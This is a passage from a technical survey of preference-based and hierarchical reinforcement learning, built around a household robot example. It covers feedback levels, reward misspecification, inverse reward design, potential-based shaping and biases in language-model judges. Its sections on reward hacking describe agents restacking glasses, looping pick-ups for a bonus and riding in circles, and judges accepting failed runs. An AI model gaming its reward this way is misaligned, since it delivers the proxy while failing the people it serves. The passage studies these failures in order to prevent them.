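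In this model, the high-level policy picks H_h goals in a row, and a low-level policy has H_l steps to reach each one. Each goal has its own low-level policy, so picking a goal amounts to picking a skill of fixed length. A judge can give reliable feedback only on sequences no longer than the larger of H_h and H_l. With 5 goals of 10 steps each, an episode lasts 50 steps, but the judge can handle at most 10. The judge can assess either one 10-step segment (low-level feedback) or a list of 5 goals (high-level feedback).

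### Why scores on short segments are enough

If the judge can give numerical scores, the agent needs only low-level feedback, and nobody has to judge a whole plan. The judge scores each step of a segment between 0 and 1, and the sum is the return for that skill. All these returns are on the same scale, so the high-level policy can add them up along each plan and compare plans by their totals.

This works only if each skill ends where the plan expects. A low-level policy that learns from its own segment alone has no reason to care about what comes next. It might collect a high score for moving the glasses quickly and finish wedged behind a chair, where the next skill can't start. Yan and Lipton therefore add a bonus κ to the low-level reward if the segment ends in the goal state:

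κ = max(C, 2H_hH_l).

C is a number large enough that the best low-level policy always reaches its goal. The other term comes from the largest loss a miss could cause. The total reward in a 50-step episode is at most 50, so ending in the wrong place could lose up to 50 in later reward. The algorithm's estimate of that later reward could also be wrong by up to 50, which brings the total to 100.

A skill can earn at most 10 from its own steps, so the bonus of 100 for reaching the goal affects its total much more. A skill that earns 9 from its steps but reaches the goal only 90% of the time averages 9 + 0.9 × 100 = 99. One that earns 2 and always reaches the goal gets 2 + 100 = 102, so training favors the second skill.

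Because the bonus pushes every skill towards its goal, the algorithm can plan as if each skill always reaches it. This keeps the high-level problem stable while the skills are still improving. Yan and Lipton prove that the total loss from learning is then bounded, up to logarithmic factors, by a sum of terms for the separate skills, so the skills' errors add up rather than multiply. With a standard learning method for each skill, the average loss per episode falls as the inverse square root of the number of episodes.

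The proof assumes that some policy can reach every goal with certainty in the time allowed. It also measures loss against the best policy for the given goals, so badly chosen goals still limit what the agent can achieve.

### Why comparisons within a goal cannot rank the goals

If the judge can only say which of two segments is better, low-level feedback may no longer be enough. Suppose the agent can pursue either of two goals, A and B, carefully or hastily. The table shows the returns in two possible worlds.

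| | A, careful | A, hasty | B, careful | B, hasty | Better goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 7 | B |
| World 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | A |

In both worlds, the careful way beats the hasty way by 1 under each goal, so under the Bradley–Terry model the judge picks the careful way about 73% of the time. The judge's answers therefore have the same distribution in both worlds, and collecting more of them would not help the learner tell the worlds apart. The learner loses 5 if it settles on A in World 1 or on B in World 2. Choosing by coin flip loses 2.5 on average in either world.

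Yan and Lipton's general proof works the same way. They construct two environments that produce identical low-level comparisons but swap a fixed amount of reward between the goals. Any deterministic learner picks the worse goal in one of the environments, however many low-level comparisons it has seen.

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of a reward scale, and here each goal in effect has its own. Comparisons between goals fix this. The careful versions of A and B differ by 5 in reward, so a judge comparing them picks the better one more than 99% of the time. Scores already share a zero point, so they avoid the problem as long as the judge's scale doesn't drift.

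Low-level comparisons are still sometimes enough. Yan and Lipton assume that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, with the same weights for every goal. Suppose a robot must choose between washing up by hand and running the dishwasher, which differ only in the time and water they use. If the robot can do each job quickly or slowly, and with more or less water, comparisons within each goal reveal how much time and water matter, and those weights can be used to rank the goals. But if the dishwasher also wakes the dog every time it runs, comparing two ways of running it will never reveal how much that matters.

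### Current and ideal execution

A judge who compares lists of goals has to imagine how the agent will pursue each goal. Yan and Lipton analyse two ways of doing this:

- Under current execution, the judge imagines the agent using its present low-level policies, including their faults.
- Under ideal execution, the judge imagines the agent carrying out every goal perfectly. In the essay example, this means asking how good the essay would be if every argument were written out perfectly.

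The two can give opposite answers. Suppose clearing the glasses by tray is worth 10, clearing them one at a time is worth 7 because it takes longer, and a failed plan is worth 0.

| Plan | Value if it works | Chance that it works | Expected value now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tray | 10 | 60% | 6.00 |
| One at a time | 7 | 95% | 6.65 |

A judge who assumes ideal execution picks the tray about 95% of the time, compared with about 34% for one who assumes current execution. The risk of failure also grows with the length of the plan. If each skill works 90% of the time and one failure ruins the plan, a five-skill plan succeeds 59% of the time and a ten-skill plan 35%. A judge who assumes ideal execution has no reason to count this against the longer plan.

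Judging plans by current execution takes more effort because the judge must know how well every skill works and keep that knowledge up to date as the skills improve. Yan and Lipton suggest that AI assistance might supply this knowledge, but leave the details to future work. Assuming ideal execution gives the judge a fixed standard, but the judge's answers then misdescribe what the agent will do.

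The analysis also shows how quickly the agent learns from each kind of feedback. N_l is the number of low-level comparisons, and N_h is the number of high-level ones. The error is the gap in return between the learned policy and the best policy for the given goals.

| Feedback | Bound on the error shrinks as |
|---|---|
| Low-level only, where that is enough | N_l^(−1/2) |
| Both levels, current execution | N_l^(−1/2) + N_h^(−1/2) |
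| Both levels, ideal execution | N_l^(−1/4) + N_h^(−1/2) |

With 10,000 low-level comparisons, N_l^(−1/2), the rate under current execution, is 0.01, and N_l^(−1/4), the rate under ideal execution, is 0.1. Reducing N_l^(−1/4) to 0.01 would take 100 million comparisons. Halving the low-level term takes four times as many comparisons under current execution and sixteen times as many under ideal execution. The bounds also contain problem-dependent constants, so these figures compare rates and do not predict a real robot's error.

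Comparing plans under ideal execution is slower because the judge's answers describe skills the agent does not yet have. The resulting bias shrinks only as low-level comparisons bring the skills closer to the ideal. More high-level comparisons add answers with the same bias.

The difference between the two rates may partly come from the proof. Both are upper bounds, so learning may be faster than either. The proof of the slower rate multiplies the size of the bias by the total size of the random noise in the answers. That noise should mostly cancel out, so a tighter proof might give a faster rate.

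### What changes when the skills are frozen

Yan and Lipton's low-level policies keep improving, so applying their results to frozen skills is an inference. Because frozen skills don't change, an engineer could run "carry the tray" a hundred times from typical starting positions, record how often it works, and give that figure to every later judge. Most of the extra work of judging current execution would then be done only once, although the figures may need updating if the robot moves to a different kitchen.

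When the skills are frozen, a judge that assumes ideal execution also introduces a permanent error. In the proofs, this bias fades because the skills approach perfection, but a frozen tray skill that works 60% of the time will still work 60% of the time however many comparisons are collected. The goal bonus can't improve frozen skills either, so it is no longer safe to plan as if every skill reaches its goal. The high-level policy has to learn where each skill actually ends up.

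A language model shown only the names of the skills will probably judge plans as if every skill always worked. A name such as "carry the tray to the kitchen" describes what happens when the skill succeeds, and the prompt doesn't include how often it fails. This is a further inference, since Yan and Lipton don't study language models as judges. A simple test would be to add measured success rates to the prompt and count how many of the model's answers change.

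The designer could instead show the judge recordings of real runs, but comparing single runs can also mislead. With the figures in the tray example, the judge would prefer the tray run about 58% of the time, because the tray plan usually works and looks better when it does. A score fitted to the names of the plans would therefore rank the tray plan first, even though the one-at-a-time plan has the higher average. A reward model fitted to what happened in each run, such as how many glasses arrived intact, avoids this mistake because the high-level learner can average over good and bad runs. Motif uses this kind of reward, scoring captions of events that have already happened.

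### Skills that change and subgoals out of reach

Other methods train the skills and the high-level policy together. As in feudal designs, the high-level policy sets subgoals, and the low-level policy has a fixed number of steps to reach each one. This creates two problems.

The first problem is non-stationarity, which freezing the skills avoids. As the skills change, the high-level policy's past experience goes out of date. Many learners store and reuse that experience in a replay buffer, so outdated records keep affecting training. The second problem is infeasible subgoals, which the low-level policy can't yet reach. They make it harder to tell which subgoals are useful.

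Singh, Suttle and colleagues (2024), in *PIPER*, tackle non-stationarity with a learned reward. PIPER works as follows:

1. It takes two sequences of states and subgoals from the replay buffer.
2. It scores each sequence with the environment's own sparse reward, which is −1 whenever a subgoal's time runs out with the agent still far from the final goal and 0 otherwise. The sequence with the higher total becomes the preferred one.
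3. It fits a reward model to many such preferences.
4. It replaces the old high-level rewards in the replay buffer with the reward model's scores, then trains the high-level policy on them.

PIPER makes the comparisons without a person or a language model. Since most sequences never reach the final goal, many pairs would tie, so PIPER also labels the pairs as if the agent had been aiming for other goals, a technique called hindsight relabelling. To discourage infeasible subgoals, it adds a term based on the low-level policy's value estimate, which is low for subgoals the policy rarely reaches. Singh and colleagues report success rates above 50% on difficult simulated robot tasks where most other methods made little progress.

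Replacing the old rewards fixes only part of the non-stationarity. Each stored record also contains the state the agent reached, which still reflects the low-level policy in use when it was collected.

*Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor, DIPPER, that removes the reward model. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons by making the choices in the preferred sequence more likely and those in the other less likely. The preferences again come from the environment's sparse reward. DIPPER trains its high-level policy on these fixed labels, so the policy does not have to keep adapting to a reward that changes with the skills.

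DIPPER discourages infeasible subgoals by including the low-level policy's shortfall. If V is the value that the present low-level policy achieves for a subgoal, and V* is the value that the best low-level policy would achieve, the shortfall is d = V* − V. For two subgoals g₁ and g₂ in the same state, the method's formula implies that

log-odds of choosing g₁ over g₂ = [r(g₁) − r(g₂) − λ(d(g₁) − d(g₂))] / β.

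Here r is the reward implied by the preferences, λ weights the shortfall, and β sets how random the choices are. Suppose g₁ has a reward 1 higher than the alternative but a shortfall 1.5 larger, and both λ and β are 1. The log-odds of choosing g₁ are −0.5, so the high-level policy chooses it about 38% of the time. Without the shortfall term, it would choose g₁ 73% of the time.

As written, this term measures how much the low-level policy still has to learn. It does not penalise a subgoal that no policy could reach, because V and V* would then be about equal. V* is irrelevant for a frozen skill, which will never reach it. V, which PIPER uses, is a better guide to what the robot can do now.

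In the experiments, DIPPER improved on the other methods by up to 40% at picking up and placing an object, pushing an object, and operating a simulated kitchen. All methods had one human demonstration for these tasks. On the easier maze task, three of the other methods beat it. DIPPER also outperformed PIPER on every task, but the comparison used a version of PIPER without hindsight relabelling. Removing the shortfall term made DIPPER worse, which supports the view that feasible subgoals matter.

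Singh and colleagues also measure feasibility directly, by how close the agent gets to each subgoal and how high the subgoal's value is under the low-level policy. DIPPER did well on both measures. A high-level policy could do the same by setting trivial subgoals, which they report happens when λ is too large, so the success rates are needed to show that DIPPER's subgoals were useful as well as easy.

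Two 2024 papers by Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues describe earlier forms of the method. *DIPPER* presents it as a way to learn from human preferences and shows a human annotator in its overview diagram. *Hierarchical Preference Optimization* already takes the preferences from the environment's reward. The papers share most of their authors, so their results do not independently confirm one another.

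| Method | How it trains the high-level policy | Source of preferences | Main reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPER | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Sparse environment reward | Over 50% success on difficult tasks |
| DIPPER, 2024 | DPO with a term for feasible subgoals | Presented as human | Over 40% success on complex tasks |
| Hierarchical Preference Optimization | DPO with a term for feasible subgoals | Sparse environment reward | Up to 35% better than other methods |
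| DIPPER, 2026 | DPO with a term for feasible subgoals | Sparse environment reward | Up to 40% better than other methods |

Preferences based on the environment's reward fall between Yan and Lipton's two categories, because they record how well a plan worked when the agent tried it. Singh and colleagues call these labels stationary, and a stored label does stay fixed. But if a good plan failed because the low-level policy was still poorly trained, the label still counts against the plan after the skill has improved. Labels collected after the skills are frozen don't go out of date this way.

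LGR2, a related system from 2024, uses a language model to turn a written instruction into a reward function for the high-level policy. It then uses this function to replace the old rewards in the replay buffer, without any comparisons. The reward function doesn't change as the skills improve, but the stored end states can still go out of date, as they can in PIPER.

### Multiplying by the chance of success

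SayCan, a robot planner that Google researchers introduced in 2022, separates the two questions that a judge of plans would otherwise have to answer together. A language model estimates how well each skill fits the instruction, and a value function learned from the robot's experience estimates whether the skill would succeed from the present state. The robot runs the skill with the highest product:

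score = language model's probability for the skill × estimated probability of success.

Suppose the instruction is to fetch a glass and the robot is in the hallway. The language model might give "pick up the glass" a score of 0.6 and "go to the kitchen" a score of 0.3. With no glass in reach, the first skill has a 5% chance of success and the second has a 90% chance. Multiplying each score by the chance of success gives 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the kitchen. The system then adds that step to the prompt and scores all the skills again.

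SayCan's success estimate accounts for how well the robot can currently execute each skill, so the language model doesn't have to. An initiation set serves a similar purpose, but it can only allow or forbid a skill, while SayCan's estimate can also favour more reliable skills. This suits a frozen library because the estimates stay valid as long as the robot works in similar conditions.

But the product scores one skill at a time, so it can favour a skill that is likely to succeed but leaves the robot badly placed for the next one. It also doesn't account for how bad a failure would be. A 60% chance of success lowers a skill's score by the same factor whether failure means trying a door handle again or dropping a tray of glasses.

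## Misspecified rewards for individual tasks

A judge who knows exactly how reliable each skill is can still produce a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. A reward is misspecified when it ranks some policies differently from the intended objective, meaning what the designer actually wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the observation that misspecification is common because the designer's wishes are too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy.

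The definition uses rankings because different reward values can encode the same preferences. For example, doubling every reward doubles every return but doesn't change how policies rank. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies. A reward can also be nearly right everywhere and still rank the wrong policy highest.

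### Misspecification, bias and hacking

Suppose the owner asks the household robot to clear the glasses from the table. She wants them in the kitchen, unbroken. A language model compares records of earlier runs and tends to choose those that mention neat stacks, even though she doesn't care about stacking. The reward model fitted to these choices therefore rewards stacking.

| What the robot does | Value to the owner | Proxy reward |
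|---|---|---|
| Carries the glasses one at a time | 10 | 10 |
| Stacks them once and carries the stack | 8 | 12 |
| Stacks and restacks them all evening | 0 | 20 |

The language model's tendency to favour stacks is a preference bias. The misspecification is the mismatch between the two columns, which exists as soon as someone fits the reward, even if no robot trains on it. Reward hacking requires optimisation. It occurs if training moves the robot from carrying glasses to restacking them, which doubles the proxy reward while the value to the owner falls to zero.

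A bias does not always cause misspecification, since a very slight bias toward stacks might not change any ranking. Misspecification can also arise without bias, for example when an engineer forgets to mention breakages. If the library has no stacking skill, only the first row of the table is possible, so this misspecified reward does no harm until someone adds that skill.

### How a task reward goes wrong

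The simplest mistake is to leave out a requirement. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot about his food and his family. A skill library makes omissions easy to overlook, because someone who reads "carry the tray" in a list of skills may assume the skill already avoids breaking things and leave breakages out of the reward.

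Sometimes the author remembers a requirement, but the reward has no access to the variable needed to check it. The flat programs that GPT-4o wrote for Qian and colleagues had to rely on a guess about what the robot had last delivered. Similarly, an owner might want the dishwasher to run only when electricity is cheap, but the reward program receives camera images and no prices. Its author might use darkness outside as a substitute for low prices. This works well enough in June but badly in December, when it is dark by five and electricity is most expensive.

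A bonus can reward a sensible behavior but be the wrong size. Suppose a robot takes five noisy steps to deliver a glass and earns 10 on the fifth, which is worth 6.56 at the start with γ = 0.9. The designer adds a bonus for every quiet step, which the robot can collect forever by standing still. With a bonus of 0.5 per step, standing still has a discounted value of 5, so the robot delivers the glass. With a bonus of 1, standing still is worth 10, so the robot does that instead.

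Finally, a reward can be wrong in a situation its designer didn't anticipate. For example, an engineer gives the robot a reward of 1 for each object it moves from the table to the sink, and tests this on tables laid with cups and plates. The reward works in every test, but when the owner leaves her laptop on the table, the robot is rewarded for putting that in the sink too.

### Treating the reward as evidence

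Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an agent should treat such a reward as evidence of what the designer wanted rather than take it literally, and should interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. They call the problem of inferring the true reward from the written one inverse reward design.

In their model, the reward for a trajectory is wᵀφ, where φ counts features, such as cups or laptops in the sink, and w gives each feature a weight. The designer wrote the weights w̃, but the true weights are w*. The main assumption is that a designer is likelier to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour that is good by the true reward in the training environment:

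P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*ᵀφ̃).

Here φ̃ is the average feature count of an agent that optimises w̃ in the training environment, and β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some candidate w is the true set of weights:

P(w* = w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the proxy. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written, so scoring all behaviour highly doesn't make a candidate more probable.

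Suppose the training table holds three cups, β is 1, and the designer has only two proxies. One leads the robot to put all three cups in the sink, and the other leads it to leave them. If a cup in the sink is truly worth 1, the behaviours are worth 3 and 0, so the designer picks the sink proxy with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95%. If a cup in the sink is worth −1, that probability is about 5%. A robot that starts out considering both values equally likely and is given the sink proxy should therefore be about 95% sure that a cup in the sink is worth 1.

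The training table had no laptop, so neither proxy would have led the robot to put one in the sink. The designer's choice between the proxies would therefore be the same whether a laptop in the sink is worth 1 or −50, so that choice doesn't change the robot's beliefs about laptops.

This uncertainty affects behaviour only if the robot takes it into account when planning. Maximising the average reward over the candidates is the same as using their average weights, which discards the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of candidates and had the agent maximise its reward under the worst of them. If −50 is in the sample, the robot leaves the laptop alone.

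"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward for a map of dirt and grass, but the test maps also contain 5% lava. An agent that takes the reward literally drives through lava when that is the shorter route to the target, while an agent using inverse reward design mostly avoids it. The method also worked when the agent had no lava detector and only 50 noisy measurements per cell. Both agents did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal agent did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The agent using inverse reward design had a harder inference problem, because the designer's reward now depended on the labels and was no longer a weighted sum of the measurements.

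Worst-case planning makes the agent avoid unfamiliar things even when they are good, so the household robot might leave a new kind of soup bowl on the table. The agent's choices also depend on where zero falls on the reward scale, which does not affect ordinary planning. Using the average behaviour from training as the reference point worked best in Lavaland, where the test maps closely resembled the training map.

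Applying the method to rewards written by a language model raises further doubts. The method requires specifying which situations the reward's author had in mind. An engineer can list the tables used for testing, but for a language model the closest equivalent is probably the situations described in the prompt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the designer's errors follow a simple pattern, and they leave systematic bias to later work.

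### A bonus for every pick-up

A badly designed bonus for progress can make the robot avoid finishing the task. Suppose that delivering a cup earns 4 and ends the task, every skill takes one step, and γ is 0.9. An engineer adds a bonus of 1 for each completed pick-up. Picking up the cup and delivering it earns

1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6.

But the robot can also pick up the cup, drop it and pick it up again, which earns the bonus on every other step:

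1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26.

The best policy under this reward never delivers the cup. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of reward shaping, describes a well-known real case. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it rode in circles to collect the reward.

A bonus below about 0.84 would make delivery the better choice here. That limit depends on the discount factor and drops to 0.08 at γ = 0.99. An engineer who relies on choosing the right bonus size has to recalculate the limit for each task.

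### Potential-based shaping over skills

The shaping bonuses that Müller and Kudenko use close this loophole, because the robot pays a bonus back when it undoes its progress. For a skill that runs for k steps from state s to state s′, the bonus is the discounted potential at the end minus the potential at the start:

γᵏΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Take an episode with two skills, the first lasting j steps and the second k. The second bonus arrives j steps later, so it is discounted by γʲ, and the total is

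[γʲΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γʲ[γᵏΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γʲ⁺ᵏΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The terms for the middle state cancel, and with more skills, so do those for every intermediate state. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. From a given start, shaping therefore changes every high-level policy's return by the same amount, whichever skills it picks and however long they take. This preserves the ranking of all policies, not just the best one. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes this for flat agents.

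In the cup example, let the potential be 1 while the robot holds the cup and 0 otherwise. Picking up the cup then gives a reward of 0.9. Dropping it one step later gives a reward of −1, which is discounted to −0.9, so the total reward for the loop is zero.

| Behaviour | Task reward only | With 1 per pick-up | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and deliver | 3.60 | 4.60 | 3.60 |
| Pick up and drop forever | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |

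The guarantee depends on the potential of the state where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. At γ = 0.9, entering the first earns 109 and entering the second earns 900, so the agent prefers the state with no task reward. Setting both final potentials to 0 fixes this. If the designer cuts the episode off after a fixed number of steps, the last state also needs a potential of 0, but it can keep its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of another episode.

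The rule that the potential must be 0 at the end applies to the episode, not to each skill. If the designer set the potential to 0 whenever a skill stopped, each choice of skill would subtract Φ(s) from the reward with nothing to offset it, and the robot would avoid making choices in promising states. For tasks that never end, it is enough that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because the discounted potential then shrinks to zero.

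The exponent must also match the skill's actual duration. If a ten-step skill ends in a state with potential 1, the correct first term is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. An engineer who copies the one-step formula uses 0.9 instead, which gives the robot 0.55 too much reward for choosing a slow skill.

Within these limits, the potential can be flexible. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials that depend on the history of states. Müller and Kudenko rely on an earlier result that lets the potential change during training. Potentials that depend on the choice of action, or here of skill, need more care. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that the agent must remove them from its final learned values before using those values to choose. The same paper reports that a method for converting any reward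 into potential-based form can change the optimal policy.

Researchers have used shaping similarly at the upper level of a hierarchy. *S3* (2026) gives a high-level agent a potential-based reward over a fixed number of steps. In *Potential Based Reward Shaping for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gao and Toni (2015) added shaping to MAXQ and proved that the resulting algorithm converges under certain conditions. The algorithm learned much better than plain MAXQ when given good hints, and could still converge when given misleading ones.

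Shaping cannot repair the task reward. If the task reward ignores broken glasses, the shaped reward does too. Shaping also cannot express a preference that is meant to change the ranking of policies, such as finishing the cups before starting the plates. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that any other kind of added reward may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. A designer who adds a reward for order therefore has to check its size directly and look for loopholes in it.

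### One reward for each task

Each task that reuses the skill library needs its own reward, and each reward is another chance to make a mistake. If each reward has a 5% chance of a serious error and the errors are independent, a set of twenty rewards has a 64% chance of containing at least one. People also tend to test a reward less carefully if they will use it for one evening than if they will use it for years.

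Good skills can keep each reward short, as they did in Qian and colleagues' Kitchen tests, and short rewards are less likely to contain errors. If each condition in a reward has a 2% chance of being wrong, twenty rewards with ten conditions each will contain an error about 98% of the time, while twenty rewards with two conditions each will contain one about 55% of the time. Someone still has to check the short rewards. They are also short because they leave some requirements to the skills. If neither the reward nor the training of the skill covered wet floors, nothing will keep the robot off them.

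Having many rewards can also be an advantage. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy reward for each training environment, and each proxy has to work only in that environment. A version of the inference from inverse reward design then combines the proxies into one set of beliefs about the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the true reward can be richer than any of the proxies, so several simple reward functions can together provide evidence about the many things the designer wants.

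The combined estimate assumes that the designer wrote each proxy independently, given the true reward. A single language model that writes all twenty will probably leave out the same things each time, so agreement among its rewards is weaker evidence than agreement among independently written ones.

### Testing a generated reward before using it

A language model can write several candidate rewards for a task, and someone has to choose one. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, compare candidates during training, since a reward that helps a beginner may not suit an agent that has already learned the basics. RHyVE works as follows:

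1. It pauses training at a checkpoint and makes one copy of the agent for each candidate, usually three.
2. It trains each copy briefly on its own candidate reward.
3. It scores all the copies with the same measure of success.
4. It repeats the comparison, and treats the result as reliable only if one candidate wins at least three-quarters of the time by a clear margin.
5. It keeps one reward if the same candidate always wins, and switches once if a stable later winner overtakes an earlier one. If the results are unclear, it does not switch.

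The main experiment used a simulated robot arm and a cabinet. No comparison was reliable at the first checkpoint, and comparisons at later checkpoints were only sometimes reliable. At checkpoint 1,500, one candidate won every time after the copies had trained for 100 updates, but a different one won every time after 400.

Wu and colleagues then compared training schedules, with eight runs of each.

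| Training schedule | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Reward close to the task throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training equal to the cost of the tests | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Reward for early progress for 50 epochs, then the reward close to the task | 0.389 | 0.163 |

The peaks varied so much between runs that the gap between 0.215 and 0.389 could easily be chance (p = 0.305), and extra training alone closes most of it. The better final success is more promising. However, the switch at epoch 50 apparently came long before the first checkpoint at which RHyVE compared the copies (500), so the result supports changing the reward early in training more than it supports RHyVE's way of deciding when to change it.

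When a language model wrote the rewards, results depended on the set of candidates. In a lightly filtered set, starting with the early reward raised peak success from 0.211 to 0.639. In a more carefully curated set, peak success rose only from 0.145 to 0.207, and not switching did best in the three runs used to choose a schedule. RHyVE also works best with few candidates. On the cabinet task, it always found the best candidate among three or five, but it found the best of ten only half the time.

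With a frozen library, the copies would retrain only the high-level policy, so the test should need less compute. But RHyVE needs a trusted measure of success, and it can only find the reward that does best on that measure. If success means only that the glasses are in the kitchen, RHyVE can still select a reward that leads to chipped glasses.

The reward can also be checked without any training. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) concerns language-model agents that change travel, banking and office records, with written rules that block forbidden changes and supply the reward. The paper recommends replaying the untrained agent's runs through the rules to see whether they block any change that the task requires. Of 71 training runs that had completed the task but apparently broken a rule, there were 26 in which the rules had wrongly refused a legitimate change. For the household robot,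 this would mean checking that the reward doesn't penalize runs the owner was happy with. The check relies on runs whose correct outcome is already known.

*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) asks for labels of real failures. Before using a verifier as a reward, the designer should measure how well its scores separate failed runs from successful ones. Even a reward that separates old runs well may be a poor training target, because training may favour the behaviour that the reward scores wrongly. *IR³* (2026) therefore tests a reward by training a new policy on it and scoring that policy with a ground-truth reward. Its experiments reconstructed the rewards of language models from their behaviour, and policies trained on the reconstructed rewards kept 96 to 99% of the original improvement.

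The ground truth in these tests is often another proxy. *IR³* uses reward models, and *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses a toxicity classifier in place of human annotators. A generated reward that passes such a test agrees with that proxy, which may itself be flawed.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that language model training is robust to erroneous rewards, which would make careful checking less urgent. It studies whether agreement between the verifier that supplies the training reward and a more trusted "golden" verifier predicts how well the trained model performs. It doesn't try to establish which errors cause which outcomes. This matters a lot for a household robot, because random errors affect good and bad behaviour alike and tend to average out, while a forgotten requirement always causes errors in the same direction. A verifier that is wrong every time a glass breaks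 could still agree with the golden one on 99 runs out of 100.

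## Biases in language-model preferences

A language model that compares a household robot's runs will get some comparisons wrong. Random errors partly cancel out as labels accumulate, but if the errors all favour the same feature, more labels only reinforce the mistake in the reward model.

### Random errors and tilted ones

Suppose an accurate annotator prefers run A to run B 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A is then worth 2.20 more than B. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, A keeps four-fifths of its wins and gains a fifth of B's:

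0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74.

The fitted gap shrinks to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, but A stays ahead, as it would at any flip rate below one half.

Now suppose that no labels flip, but the annotator adds 1.5 to the score of any run with neatly stacked glasses. Run B has stacks, run A doesn't, and B is actually worse by 1. B looks better by 0.5 to this annotator, who picks it about 62% of the time instead of 27%. Collecting ten times as many labels would only make the estimate of that 62% more precise.

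Müller and Kudenko tested the effect of random errors by replacing their vision-language model with a program that produced correct labels and then flipped a chosen share of them at random. On a door-opening task, with 20 training runs per setting, the labels began to speed up learning when about 60% of them were correct. The labels served only as shaping bonuses, so the exact size of the bonuses mattered little.

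Random errors do more damage when the agent adds up the fitted scores, because they shrink large gaps more than small ones. Suppose one plan contains a single event worth 4 and another contains three events worth 1 each, and the annotator compares each event with a neutral one worth 0. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, the fitted score of the large event falls to 1.32 and that of each small event falls to 0.57. The three small events total 1.71, so the worse plan gets the higher score.

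### Bias towards a place in the prompt

Many language models favour either the first item or the last. This bias is systematic, but it depends on position, so randomising the order turns it into noise for any given pair. Randomising doesn't help with a bias towards content, which affects a run in any position. In the table, A is truly better than B by 1.

| Annotator | A wins when shown first | A wins when shown second | Average | Fitted gap |
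|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 73% | 73% | 73% | 1.00 |
| Adds 1.5 to the first item | 92% | 38% | 65% | 0.62 |
| Adds 1.5 to B's stacks | 38% | 38% | 38% | −0.50 |

Müller and Kudenko measured order bias on images of robot tasks. For each of four MetaWorld tasks, they showed Ovis2, a vision-language model with 16 billion parameters, every pairing of 100 images in both orders. It picked the second image in 81 to 94% of the 10,000 labels per task. But in a simulated kitchen, Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion parameters, picked the second image in only 40 to 56% of labels.

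Randomising the image order removes the bias towards one position, but the remaining preferences can still be wrong. An annotator that always picks the second image is right in exactly one of the two orders for each pair, so its accuracy is about 50%. Ovis2 scored 59% and 55% on two tasks but only 48% and 49% on the other two. Accuracy can fall below 50% only if, among the pairs where Ovis2 chose the same image in both orders, it was wrong more often than right. Müller and Kudenko describe the results on the latter two tasks as no better than chance and suggest that the bright green drawer and the odd door handle confused the model. The images came from only two runs per task, so the tendency towards wrong answers may be specific to those runs.

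### Judges that approve of failed runs

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest set of measurements on agent behaviour. Language models with image input judged about 1,300 runs by agents working on websites and desktop computers. The agents had succeeded in 47% of the web tasks and 22% of the desktop tasks. Nearly all the judges readily accepted successful runs, and many also accepted failed ones.

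| Judge | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs caught | Failed runs caught with a two-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 34% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 44% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 78% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 86% | 78% | 87% |

Stronger models did better, but GPT-5 still judged more than a fifth of the failures to be successes. The bias also hurt an agent that relied on the verdicts. A simulated robot that had to assemble a stand and hang a tool on it completed the whole task in 24% of attempts on its own, in 16% with an ordinary judge supervising it, and in 32% when the judge used the two-step prompt.

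These are verdicts on single runs rather than comparisons between runs. Leniency that raises every score equally would cancel out in a comparison, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores. But if a judge rightly approves one run and wrongly approves another, both get the same verdict, which removes the difference that the reward model should learn.

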